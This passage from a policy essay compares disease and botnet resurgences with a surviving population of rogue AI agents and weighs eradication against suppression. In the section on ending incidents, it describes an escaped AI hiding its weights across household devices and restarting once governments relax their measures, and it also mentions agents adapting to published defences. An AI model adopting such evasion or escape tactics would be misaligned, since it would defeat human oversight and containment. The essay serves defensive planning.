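Lapses in malaria control are unusually well documented. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Malaria resurgence*, searched medical databases for reports of the disease coming back. They counted a resurgence only if infections rose for more than one year or transmission season, in a place where control measures had previously brought them down. After screening 927 records, they found 75 resurgences in 61 countries, from the 1930s to the 2000s. Two reviewers classified every cause the literature suggested, and many resurgences had more than one.

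| Suggested cause | Number of the 75 resurgences |
|---|---|
| Weakened control programme, for any reason | 68 (91%) |
| – Shortage of money or other resources | 37 |
| – Complacency or poor execution | 32 |
| – War or disaster | 17 |
| – Deliberate halt to control measures | 17 |
| – Loss of public cooperation | 7 |
| Conditions more favourable to malaria, such as migration or new irrigation | 44 (59%) |
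| Resistance to insecticides or drugs | 24 (32%) |

Lack of money was the most common reason for a malaria programme to weaken (37 events, or 39 according to the paper's abstract). In several cases, donors seem to have withdrawn because malaria had become rare. In Thailand, the share of blood tests that found the parasite fell to 1.7% in 1969. The country lost its foreign aid for malaria control in 1970, and within six years the share was 8%. Swaziland cut its malaria staff from 36 to seven once people no longer saw the disease as a public health problem, and epidemics with thousands of cases followed.

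Sri Lanka had one of the steepest reversals. Spraying houses with insecticide reduced malaria there from 2.8 million cases in 1946 to 17 in 1963, 11 of which came from abroad. The country then stopped spraying, as WHO advised for places where malaria seemed to have stopped spreading. Surveillance also weakened, and more people were moving around the country to mine and farm. Cases rose from 150 in 1964 to 538,000 in 1969, doubling about every five months on average.

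The evidence on causes is weaker than the percentages make it look. Detailed analysis supported only 45 of the 273 suggested causes, although 27 of those 45 also involved a weakened programme. The review covered only resurgences, so it cannot show how often a programme weakened without one. Uganda provides a better test of cause. According to *Resurgent and delayed malaria*, malaria returned rapidly there after a successful control programme ended, and spraying worked again once it resumed.

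Malaria has returned less often in countries that eliminated it than in those that only suppressed it. Cohen and colleagues found that only four of 50 programmes that eliminated malaria later suffered a resurgence. The countries that eliminated it may have started with more favourable conditions, but they include Taiwan, where malaria could spread easily and the programme relied on foreign donors.

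### Measles in the Americas

On 17 November 2026, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) withdrew measles elimination status from the United States, Mexico and Bolivia, according to Inquisitr's *PAHO strips US, Mexico and Bolivia of measles elimination status* (2026). The United States had held the status since 2000. A country can keep it despite imported cases and short outbreaks, as long as no chain of infection lasts 12 months.

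By 12 November 2026, American health authorities had counted 5,412 measles cases for the year, the most since 1991, and more than 590 people had gone to hospital. States reported ten deaths, and 92.4% of children starting kindergarten had received the measles vaccine, according to Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026).

That share is too low because measles is extremely contagious. Where nobody is immune, one person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others. To keep R below 1, more than about 92% to 94% of people must be immune (1 − 1/12 to 1 − 1/18). A national average of 92.4% is close to that threshold, but unvaccinated children often cluster in particular schools and communities, where measles can spread easily. The vaccine also fails to protect a few of the children who receive it.

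The number of unprotected pupils rose slowly as each new school year added more. Parents who had never seen measles had less reason to fear it, and some also distrust vaccines or the officials who recommend them. PAHO's director, Jarbas Barbosa, said that elimination is not achieved once and for all.

### The return of the screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle and other warm-blooded animals, sometimes including people. A female normally mates only once, so if her mate is sterile, none of her eggs hatch. Beginning in the 1950s, American scientists bred enormous numbers of flies, sterilised them with radiation and released them to outnumber the wild males. This cleared the United States by 1982 and Mexico by 1991 (Dent, 2026, *A U.S.-Mexico Partnership Beat Screwworms Once. Why Are They Back?*). The campaign eventually pushed the fly back to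 the jungle between Panama and Colombia, where continual releases of sterile flies formed a barrier.

By then most American ranchers no longer had to think about screwworms. Between 2011 and 2012, the US agriculture department's screwworm funding fell from $27.7 million to $20.2 million. In 2012 the United States and Mexico dissolved the joint commission that had run their campaign. A year later Mexico closed a backup fly factory that had cost about $4 million a year, in Chiapas, near its southern border. That left Panama with the only factory on the continent.

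The fly broke through the barrier in early 2023. That April, officials decided to raise production in Panama from 20 million sterile flies a week to 100 million, but the increase took 19 months, according to Reuters' *How the US was left exposed to the flesh-eating screwworm* (2026). Mexico confirmed its first cases the month the factory reached its target. A change of government delayed Mexico's own plans by three or four months, and its new factory opened only in June 2026. By then the fly had reached 27 Mexican states.

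The United States confirmed its first case of New World screwworm in the current outbreak on 3 June 2026. By mid-November it had 139 cases in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, 53 of them from that month, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states* (2026). Mexico has had about 51,000 cases. The two working factories produce about 150 million sterile flies a week, while experts recommend 500 million, as many as the 1960s campaign used. A new factory in Texas should start production in spring 2027.

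Keeping the Chiapas factory open from 2013 to 2026 would have cost about $52 million at the old rate, compared with $750 million for the Texas factory. Neal Wilkins, who runs a Texas ranching foundation, told Dent that keeping it open would have stopped the fly before it reached northern Mexico. His claim is plausible but uncertain. The factory had once produced up to 500 million flies a week, but as a backup it made only about 10 million, so someone would still have had to expand production. The closure left the region with much less capacity to respond to the breach in Panama, though it didn't cause the breach. Officials contained the fly when it appeared in the Florida Keys in 2016, before the wider outbreak.

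### The race between growth and rebuilding

How much a lapse costs depends on how long defenders take to restart their programme compared with how fast the threat grows:

growth during the delay = 2^(delay / doubling time)

The next table compares three doubling times. Five months is roughly the doubling time for malaria in Sri Lanka, and five days is the figure used earlier for rogue agents on household devices.

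| Delay before control resumes | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every month | Doubling every 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.1 times as many | 1.4 times | 7 times |
| 3 months | 1.5 times | 8 times | More than 250,000 times |
| 19 months | 14 times | More than 500,000 times | Limited only by the supply of vulnerable machines |

Real populations grow more slowly as they run out of hosts, so the largest figures are not forecasts. Even so, a government that needed 19 months to expand its response, as Panama did, could recover from a threat that grew like malaria but would be far too late against agents that doubled every five days. Defenders would need to have the staff, software and legal powers in place before the agents returned.

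### Emotet's return

Computer criminals have also recovered from large police operations. Emotet was a botnet that spread through infected email attachments and sold access to its machines to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized control of its servers, according to Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken*. They used the botnet to send infected computers a module that uninstalled the malware that April. This was more thorough than the disconnection of McColo, which left the spam bots in place.

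Emotet nevertheless came back on 15 November, ten months after the police operation, when machines infected by a second botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of it. NetSec.news reports that at least 246 infected devices soon became control servers for the new botnet, which was at first much smaller than the old one.

TrickBot had itself survived a takedown. Companies and officials had disabled most of its important servers by 18 October 2020, but according to SonicWall, it showed signs of recovery by December. Its survival therefore helped another botnet return, much as two lineages of rogue agents sustain each other in Cadotte's model.

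The police had cleaned the infected machines but had not stopped the operators from getting the software that built Emotet, according to Vitali Kremez, a researcher quoted in HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot*. Emotet was also still in demand. Another security firm thought the Conti ransomware gang, which had used Emotet to get into victims' networks, had pushed for its return.

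### DDoS-for-hire services after police seizures

The effects of taking down "booters" are better measured. Booters are websites that let customers pay a few dollars a month to knock other people offline by flooding them with traffic, an attack known as distributed denial of service (DDoS). *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) followed two waves of police seizures. Some of the researchers had helped the police monitor booters beforehand, and the team ran the page that visitors to the seized sites landed on, so they could count visits directly.

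| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on the number of attacks | Fell by 20–40%, then recovered within about six weeks | No clear effect |

Nine of the 11 booters in the second wave had already come back from the first. The operators seem to have learned from it. After registering a new web address, they took a median of two hours to get their site working, compared with eight hours the first time.

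The seizures did some lasting damage. Revived sites got 80–90% fewer visits than the originals, and 23 operators from the first wave never came back. But the two largest booters escaped both waves, and new ones appeared. Attacks often decrease around Christmas anyway, so the seizures may have caused only part of the first drop. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found that an earlier seizure of 15 booters, in December 2018, also reduced attack traffic only temporarily. Police seized another 27 in December 2024.

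A cheaper measure worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and during it attacks on British targets stayed flat while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared shortly after the advertisements stopped.

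### Which causes would apply to rogue AI

Budget fatigue would probably affect the hunt for rogue agents as much as it affected malaria control. If investigators found only a few agents a year, a finance ministry could reasonably ask why it was paying hundreds of people to look for them. The ministry's best evidence would be the low number of cases, but that number would be low whether the programme was working or was no longer needed.

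Ordinary computer security would continue regardless. The measures most likely to lapse are those that only rogue AI justifies, such as checks on who rents powerful servers, random inspections of devices, and agreements that let investigators work across borders. Screwworm control depended on a similar agreement. After the commission closed, some American officials told Wilkins that they had to improvise a way of working with Mexico.

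Vulnerable machines would also accumulate, much as unvaccinated children do. If suppressed rogue AIs left these machines alone for several years, owners would have little reason to replace them, and a returning agent would find many more targets than the last one did.

The police cleaned the machines Emotet had infected, but its operators remained free. People who wanted to restart a rogue AI population might also remain free, though a surviving agent might not need an operator. Cleaning infected machines also would not remove copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

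Waning immunity makes malaria resurgences more dangerous, but it would not apply to rogue AI. People in places with a lot of malaria develop partial immunity through repeated infection and lose it when the disease becomes rare, so a resurgence can be especially deadly. A patched computer does not gradually lose its patch, though its owner may undo the protection by resetting the machine or installing old software. Rainfall, temperature and mosquito movement, which contributed to many malaria resurgences, also have no close equivalent for rogue AI.

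Resistance may matter more for rogue AI than it did for malaria. Resistance contributed to only about a third of malaria resurgences, and determined programmes could often overcome it. But capable AI agents could study published defences or adopt newer models, which mosquitoes cannot do. A programme to suppress rogue AI could therefore lose control of the population even if it kept its budget and staff.

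### What has kept programmes going

Cohen and colleagues recommend running malaria control like routine vaccination, with activities and budgets planned for the long term regardless of current case numbers. Newman (2012) argues in *Relegating malaria resurgences to history* that affected countries should pay for more of their malaria control themselves. That would reduce their dependence on foreign donors, who can change their priorities at any time.

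The United States did something similar for childhood vaccines after a measles resurgence that began in 1989. In 1993 Congress created Vaccines for Children, which pays for vaccines for children from poorer families. The programme is an entitlement, so its funding doesn't depend on whether measles still seems important each year. It has lasted three decades, but it can't make parents accept a vaccine, and the country has now lost its measles elimination status. A protected budget for hunting rogue agents would similarly do little about people who refused to let anyone inspect their computers.

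Automatic measures depend less on people's attention. Schools that require vaccination protect children whose parents would otherwise have put it off, as long as exemptions are rare. Automatic software updates similarly protect computers whose owners would put off updating, and they had a large effect on earlier worms. Governments could require manufacturers to provide automatic updates for a device's whole working life.

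Regular outside review can expose a decline that the people in charge would rather not announce. The PAHO commission that examined measles was independent of the governments concerned and checked laboratory and case data for signs that one strain had spread for at least 12 months. The United States must now submit a corrective plan before it can regain its elimination status, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Loses Measles Elimination Status After Transmission Exceeds a Year* (2026).

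A 12-month test would be far too slow for agents that doubled every few days. Reviewers would have to judge the defences while cases were still rare. They could, for example, count devices without current patches, or plant harmless test programs to see how quickly defenders found them. Officials could also show these results to a finance ministry, along with the low number of agents.

Programmes also need spare capacity, which is hard to justify on a tight budget. Phillip Kaufman, an entomologist at Texas A&M University, told Dent that relying on Panama's factory alone was unwise, but that fly factories are complex and expensive to maintain. Specialists in rogue AI would be easier to retain than an idle factory because they could work on ordinary malware in quiet years. They would still need regular practice against capable agents in closed networks.

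## Choosing between eradication and long-term suppression

Suppression needs funding every year and fails if the funding stops, whereas a successful eradication campaign only has to be paid for once. The choice depends mostly on how likely eradication is to succeed and how dangerous the surviving agents would be under suppression.

### The eradication dividend

In *Eradication versus control* (2004), the economist Scott Barrett treats eradication as an investment. Suppose health workers already vaccinate so many people that slightly more vaccination would eradicate the disease. The extra vaccination raises costs for a while and prevents only a few more infections. But once the disease is gone, nobody has to vaccinate against it again. Barrett calls the present value of these savings a "dividend".

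For smallpox, international donors gave about $100 million, roughly a third of what the campaign cost, and Barrett treats this as the extra cost of eradication compared with continued control. In return, the world gained about $1.35 billion a year. If money next year counts 3% less than money today, a permanent gain is worth

value today = yearly gain / discount rate

which is $45 billion, or 450 times the cost. The United States alone saved about $150 million a year on vaccination. It would have earned its money back about 50 times over even if it had provided all the international funding.

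In *Optimal Disease Eradication*, Barrett and Hoel (2007) used a mathematical model to show that when eradication is feasible, the best policy is either a low vaccination rate or eradication, and never a high vaccination rate that falls short of eradication. A country that vaccinates at a very high rate forever spends nearly as much as eradication would cost, but never gets the savings from stopping. This seems to count against suppressing rogue AI to a handful of agents indefinitely, but the result doesn't apply if eradication is infeasible, as it may be while anyone can start a new agent from an open-weight model.

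The last cases are usually the most expensive. *Benchmarking the Cost per Person of Mass Treatment* explains that the remaining infections tend to be in remote places or among people who refuse treatment. Funders can also grow tired of a long endgame and may switch too early from treating everyone to treating only the areas with known infections. Fitzpatrick, Sankara and colleagues (2017) report in *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* that the cost per case of Guinea worm was higher in 2016, when there were 25 human cases, than at any earlier time.

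Eradication can be the cheapest choice even if the cost per treatment eventually rises. *Financial and Economic Costs of the Elimination and Eradication of Onchocerciasis* compares three ways of dealing with river blindness, a parasitic disease, in Africa from 2013 to 2045. Under eradication, the cost per treatment would fall from $2.50 to $1.50 by 2030 and then rise to $3.90, but the total cost would be $2.7 billion, compared with $4.3 billion for control.

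### A smaller dividend for rogue AI

Suppose suppressing rogue AI costs $1 billion a year. (This figure and all the others for rogue AI in the calculations below are illustrative.) After eradication, a share k of that spending has to continue, to guard against new agents. New rogue populations establish themselves at a rate of h per year, and the first one ends the savings. The dividend is then

dividend = yearly cost of suppression × (1 − k) / (discount rate + h)

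| Situation after eradication | k | h | Dividend at a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spending stops and no new population appears | 0 | 0 | $33 billion |
| Most defences stay, but no new population appears | 80% | 0 | $6.7 billion |
| All spending stops, but new populations can appear | 0 | 10% | $7.7 billion |
| Most defences stay and new populations can appear | 80% | 10% | $1.5 billion |

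Continuing defences and the arrival of new rogue AIs together reduce the savings from eradication by about 95%. Those savings alone would then rarely justify a worldwide campaign, so the case for eradication would have to rest on the harm it prevented.

### Countries that refuse to take part

Eradication has to succeed everywhere, including where conditions are worst, so one unwilling country can deprive everyone of its benefits. Barrett uses game theory, the study of choices that depend on other people's choices, to work out when this would happen.

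Some diseases are so harmful that every country gains by eliminating them at home, whatever other countries do. For other diseases, each country gains from elimination only if all the rest eliminate the disease too, so governments mainly need assurance that the others will act. In the hardest case, the last country would lose by eliminating the disease even after every other country had done so, although the world as a whole would gain. Somebody would then have to pay that country or force it to act, and WHO cannot punish governments.

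Paying worked for smallpox because most of the countries that still had the disease wanted to be rid of it but lacked money or expertise. A government that refused to let foreign investigators into its networks might not change its mind for money, especially if it thought rogue agents did more damage to its rivals than to itself. As long as it refused, everyone else would have to keep their defences up.

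Suppression doesn't need every country's agreement, but it has a weaker version of the same problem. When one country controls a disease well, its neighbours import fewer cases and have less reason to control it themselves. Barrett therefore expects countries acting separately to do too little.

### The accumulating risk of a breakout

A surviving population could also break out of suppression, meaning that it grows or improves until defenders can no longer hold it down. If the chance of this is p each year, then

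chance of a breakout within n years = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A constant 2% yearly chance compounds to about 33% over 20 years, but the total depends heavily on whether the yearly chance changes.

| Yearly chance of a breakout | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 2% and falls by a tenth each year | 8% | 16% | 18% |
| Stays at 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| Starts at 2% and rises by a tenth each year | 12% | 70% | Practically certain |

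If the yearly chance of a breakout starts at 2% and falls by a tenth each year, the total chance never goes much above 18%, however long suppression lasts. If the yearly chance stays constant or rises, a breakout eventually becomes nearly certain. A yearly chance that starts at 1% and rises by a tenth each year gives a 44% chance of a breakout over 20 years, which is worse than a constant 2% a year.

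Better open-weight models and shrinking budgets would raise the yearly chance of a breakout, while better defences and the retirement of old devices would lower it. Defenders would find it hard to tell whether the chance was rising or falling, because breakouts would be rare. Ten years without one would have a probability of 82% if the yearly chance were 2%, and still 60% if it were 5%.

### An eradication attempt that could fail

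Suppose a breakout would cause $500 billion of damage, and successful eradication would cut yearly spending from $1 billion to $0.8 billion. Over 20 years, ignoring discounting, success would save $4 billion of spending and remove the risk of a breakout from the existing population. If the attempt has a chance q of failing, it is worthwhile when

cost of the attempt < (1 − q) × (spending saved + chance of a breakout × damage)

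| Yearly chance of a breakout | Most worth paying if q is 60% | Most worth paying if q is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | $6 billion | $1 billion |
| Stays at 0.5% | $21 billion | $5 billion |
| Starts at 2% and falls by a tenth each year | $34 billion | $9 billion |
| Stays at 2% | $68 billion | $17 billion |
| Starts at 2% and rises by a tenth each year | $141 billion | $35 billion |

An eradication attempt that cost $50 billion and had a 60% chance of failing would be worthwhile if the yearly risk stayed at 2% or rose, but not if it fell. With a 90% chance of failing, it would not be worthwhile in any of the three cases.

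This calculation leaves out entirely new populations, which could appear under either policy. It also assumes that a failed eradication attempt leaves the existing population unchanged, but the attempt might reduce the number of agents for a while, or leave behind the ones that are hardest to remove.

Health economists face a similar choice when the most cost-effective way to reduce a disease is not the one most likely to eliminate it. In *Economic evaluation of disease elimination*, Antillon, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed a method for showing what it costs to switch to the strategy more likely to achieve elimination, and applied it to sleeping sickness in three settings. The method can help officials who disagree about how much elimination is worth. But it relies on simulations of how the disease would respond to each strategy, and nobody could yet build reliable simulations for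 rogue AI.

If a breakout could cause human extinction, there is no sensible figure for the damage, and the formula would favour almost any attempt that reduced the risk. But a drastic attempt could itself be catastrophic. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three measures that the United States might take alone against an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened humanity:

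- Nuclear explosions high above the Earth could damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses. It would take about 150 of them to cover a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses. Buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.
- Shutting down the internet would disrupt essential services and probably leave parts of the network working.
- AI tools could hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power, but they might also escape control.

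Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread around the world. Using them on a small remnant that had not yet done much harm would be even harder to justify.

### What a "tolerable" level could mean

Officials who chose suppression would have to decide how much rogue AI they could accept. They could cap at least four different things.

| Cap on | What defenders would have to measure | Main weakness |
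|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | The total, including agents nobody has found | One strong agent may do more harm than many weak ones |
| Computing power held | The processors that agents have rented or taken over | Better software gets more out of the same hardware |
| Harm per year | Losses due to rogue agents, separate from ordinary crime | Serious harm may appear only after the agents have become strong |
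| Capability | What the strongest surviving agent can do | Defenders can directly test only the agents they capture |

A cap on harm would be the easiest to explain to the public, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests a possible figure. It classifies an incident as a "deviation", rather than a loss of control, if the damage is below about $1.4 billion and people can easily contain it. Apollo reached this figure by adjusting a threshold from a 2011 American risk assessment for inflation. That assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion.

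The figure applies to single events, though, and people already tolerate larger losses each year from some crimes. Americans reported losing about twice as much to business email compromise in 2024. *The Loss of Control Playbook* also uses the same damage estimate to measure both how severe a scenario is and how hard it is to stop. This method can't represent a suppressed population that would do little harm but be very hard to remove.

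Governments could also set a higher limit at which they would switch from suppression to an emergency response. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as an event that could be expected to kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars of damage. It notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

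Any cap on harm from rogue AI requires investigators to work out who or what caused the harm. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at the research organisation RAND, in which current and former officials and policy analysts played senior advisers to the US president. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and at first nobody knew who was responsible. Players wanted to prepare for a military conflict if they suspected China, but responding to a rogue AI would have required rapid cooperation with China. If a well-prepared government could not quickly tell a Chinese attack from one by a rogue AI, it would largely be guessing at the yearly harm from rogue agents.

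A workable limit would probably combine harm with capability, because a population that does little damage this year could do far more after an upgrade. Defenders could estimate capability without capturing the strongest agent by finding out what hardware the agents had access to and testing the best open-weight models that would run on it. This would miss any agent running on a stolen closed model.

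### How response plans deal with the end of an incident

Existing plans for a loss of control over AI cover the beginning of an emergency in more detail than its end. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Its main recommendations cover detection, escalation and containment, and none explains how to decide that an incident is over. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

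*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic incidents by whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". Governments need response plans for the extremely costly ones. A plan is useless once recovery is impossible, so governments have to prevent that situation, for example by fitting power stations with physical shutdown controls that no software can override.

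Gruetzemacher separates containment from threat neutralisation in incidents people can still recover from. Containment cuts the AI off from the computers, networks or power it needs, but the AI may survive in a restricted form. Defenders have to neutralise it before lifting the restrictions, or it may recover. In one of the paper's examples, an AI splits its weights among many household devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news. When the program detects that governments are relaxing their emergency measures, it reassembles and restarts the model.

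According to Gruetzemacher, the only sure way to prevent this is to keep some or all of the containment measures in place indefinitely. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would give nearly complete confidence, but Gruetzemacher considers it unlikely that anyone would pay for that unless the damage had approached an existential scale.

Another of the framework's rules is that governments should use a containment measure only when the incident is doing roughly as much damage as the measure would. If the last few agents were too weak to do much damage, this would rule out shutting down networks to catch them. Combined with the rule against lifting restrictions too early, it would leave governments with mild measures that never end, which is effectively suppression.

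The Smith exercise suggests that governments are poorly prepared even for this. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as widely as they had in the scenario. They said the United States had no plan for identifying compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down. The designers wrote the wide spread into the scenario, so the players' pessimism is weak evidence of how likely such a spread is, but the missing plan is a problem at any scale.

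### Intermediate goals

Full eradication is probably most economical right after an escape. Barrett points out that eradicating a new disease takes fewer vaccinations than eradicating an established one, and therefore argues for swift action against SARS, a respiratory disease that emerged in 2002. Gruetzemacher similarly describes a short period in which an escaped AI still depends on computers that defenders can identify. If defenders miss that chance, they can still aim for something between eradication and open-ended suppression.

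**Elimination in chosen networks.** A government could try to keep rogue agents out of hospitals, power grids and large cloud services while accepting that some survive elsewhere. This would not need worldwide agreement. In the river blindness projections, elimination cost $2.9 billion and eradication $2.7 billion, so elimination achieved most of the savings of eradication. Elimination would save less with rogue AI because operators could never relax the defences of the protected networks.

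If the agents depend on cooperation, their population could not sustain itself below a critical size. Defenders who got it below that size could skip the expensive search for the last few agents, but they would have to lower the target as models improved.

**Suppression to buy time.** Defenders could hold the population down while they develop better ways to find and remove it. In the example above, where the yearly risk stays at 2% and an attempt costs $50 billion with a 60% chance of failure, attempting eradication now has an expected total cost of about $168 billion over 20 years. If defenders wait five years and research cuts the chance of failure to 20%, the total falls to about $135 billion, including the risk of a breakout while they wait. Waiting lowers the expected total only if research cuts the chance of failure below about 48%. A government that chose to wait would therefore need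 to fund the research and set a date for reviewing the decision.

### A remnant and a pause in AI development

Surviving rogue agents could also make it harder to pause AI development. In the 2024 debate among safety researchers, one participant argued that governments might want to slow development if AI systems seemed dangerously misaligned, but rogue agents would not have to comply. Agents capable of AI research could continue improving themselves and might overtake the paused laboratories. They would not need human employees, who make an illegal laboratory easier to find. The participant guessed that having quite powerful AIs at large would make a serious attempt to slow down about 20% less likely to work.

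The reply was that a world able to coordinate a pause could also severely restrict rogue agents. Both tasks would involve monitoring powerful processors and the people who rent them. Supporters of the original argument accepted that this would reduce the danger, but thought cutting off every agent might be much harder than pausing a few large companies. Processors that can run AI are already scattered around the world, and agents could work in small, separate groups.

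The reply seems stronger for weak agents. If a pause also stopped the release of new open-weight models, these agents would have to train better models themselves, with little computing power. Agents already capable of useful AI research would be more dangerous, especially if the pause lasted for many years and the laboratories' lead stopped growing.

A pause might also weaken the defenders. In an exercise based on *AI 2027*, players shut down AI systems internationally after one went rogue, but took months to do it properly. By then, a highly capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players had switched off the systems that might have competed with it. They mostly agreed that they had lost. Their judgement was about a fictional superintelligence, so it is little evidence about weaker agents. A pause agreement could reduce the risk by banning the training of stronger models while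 letting defenders keep using existing ones.
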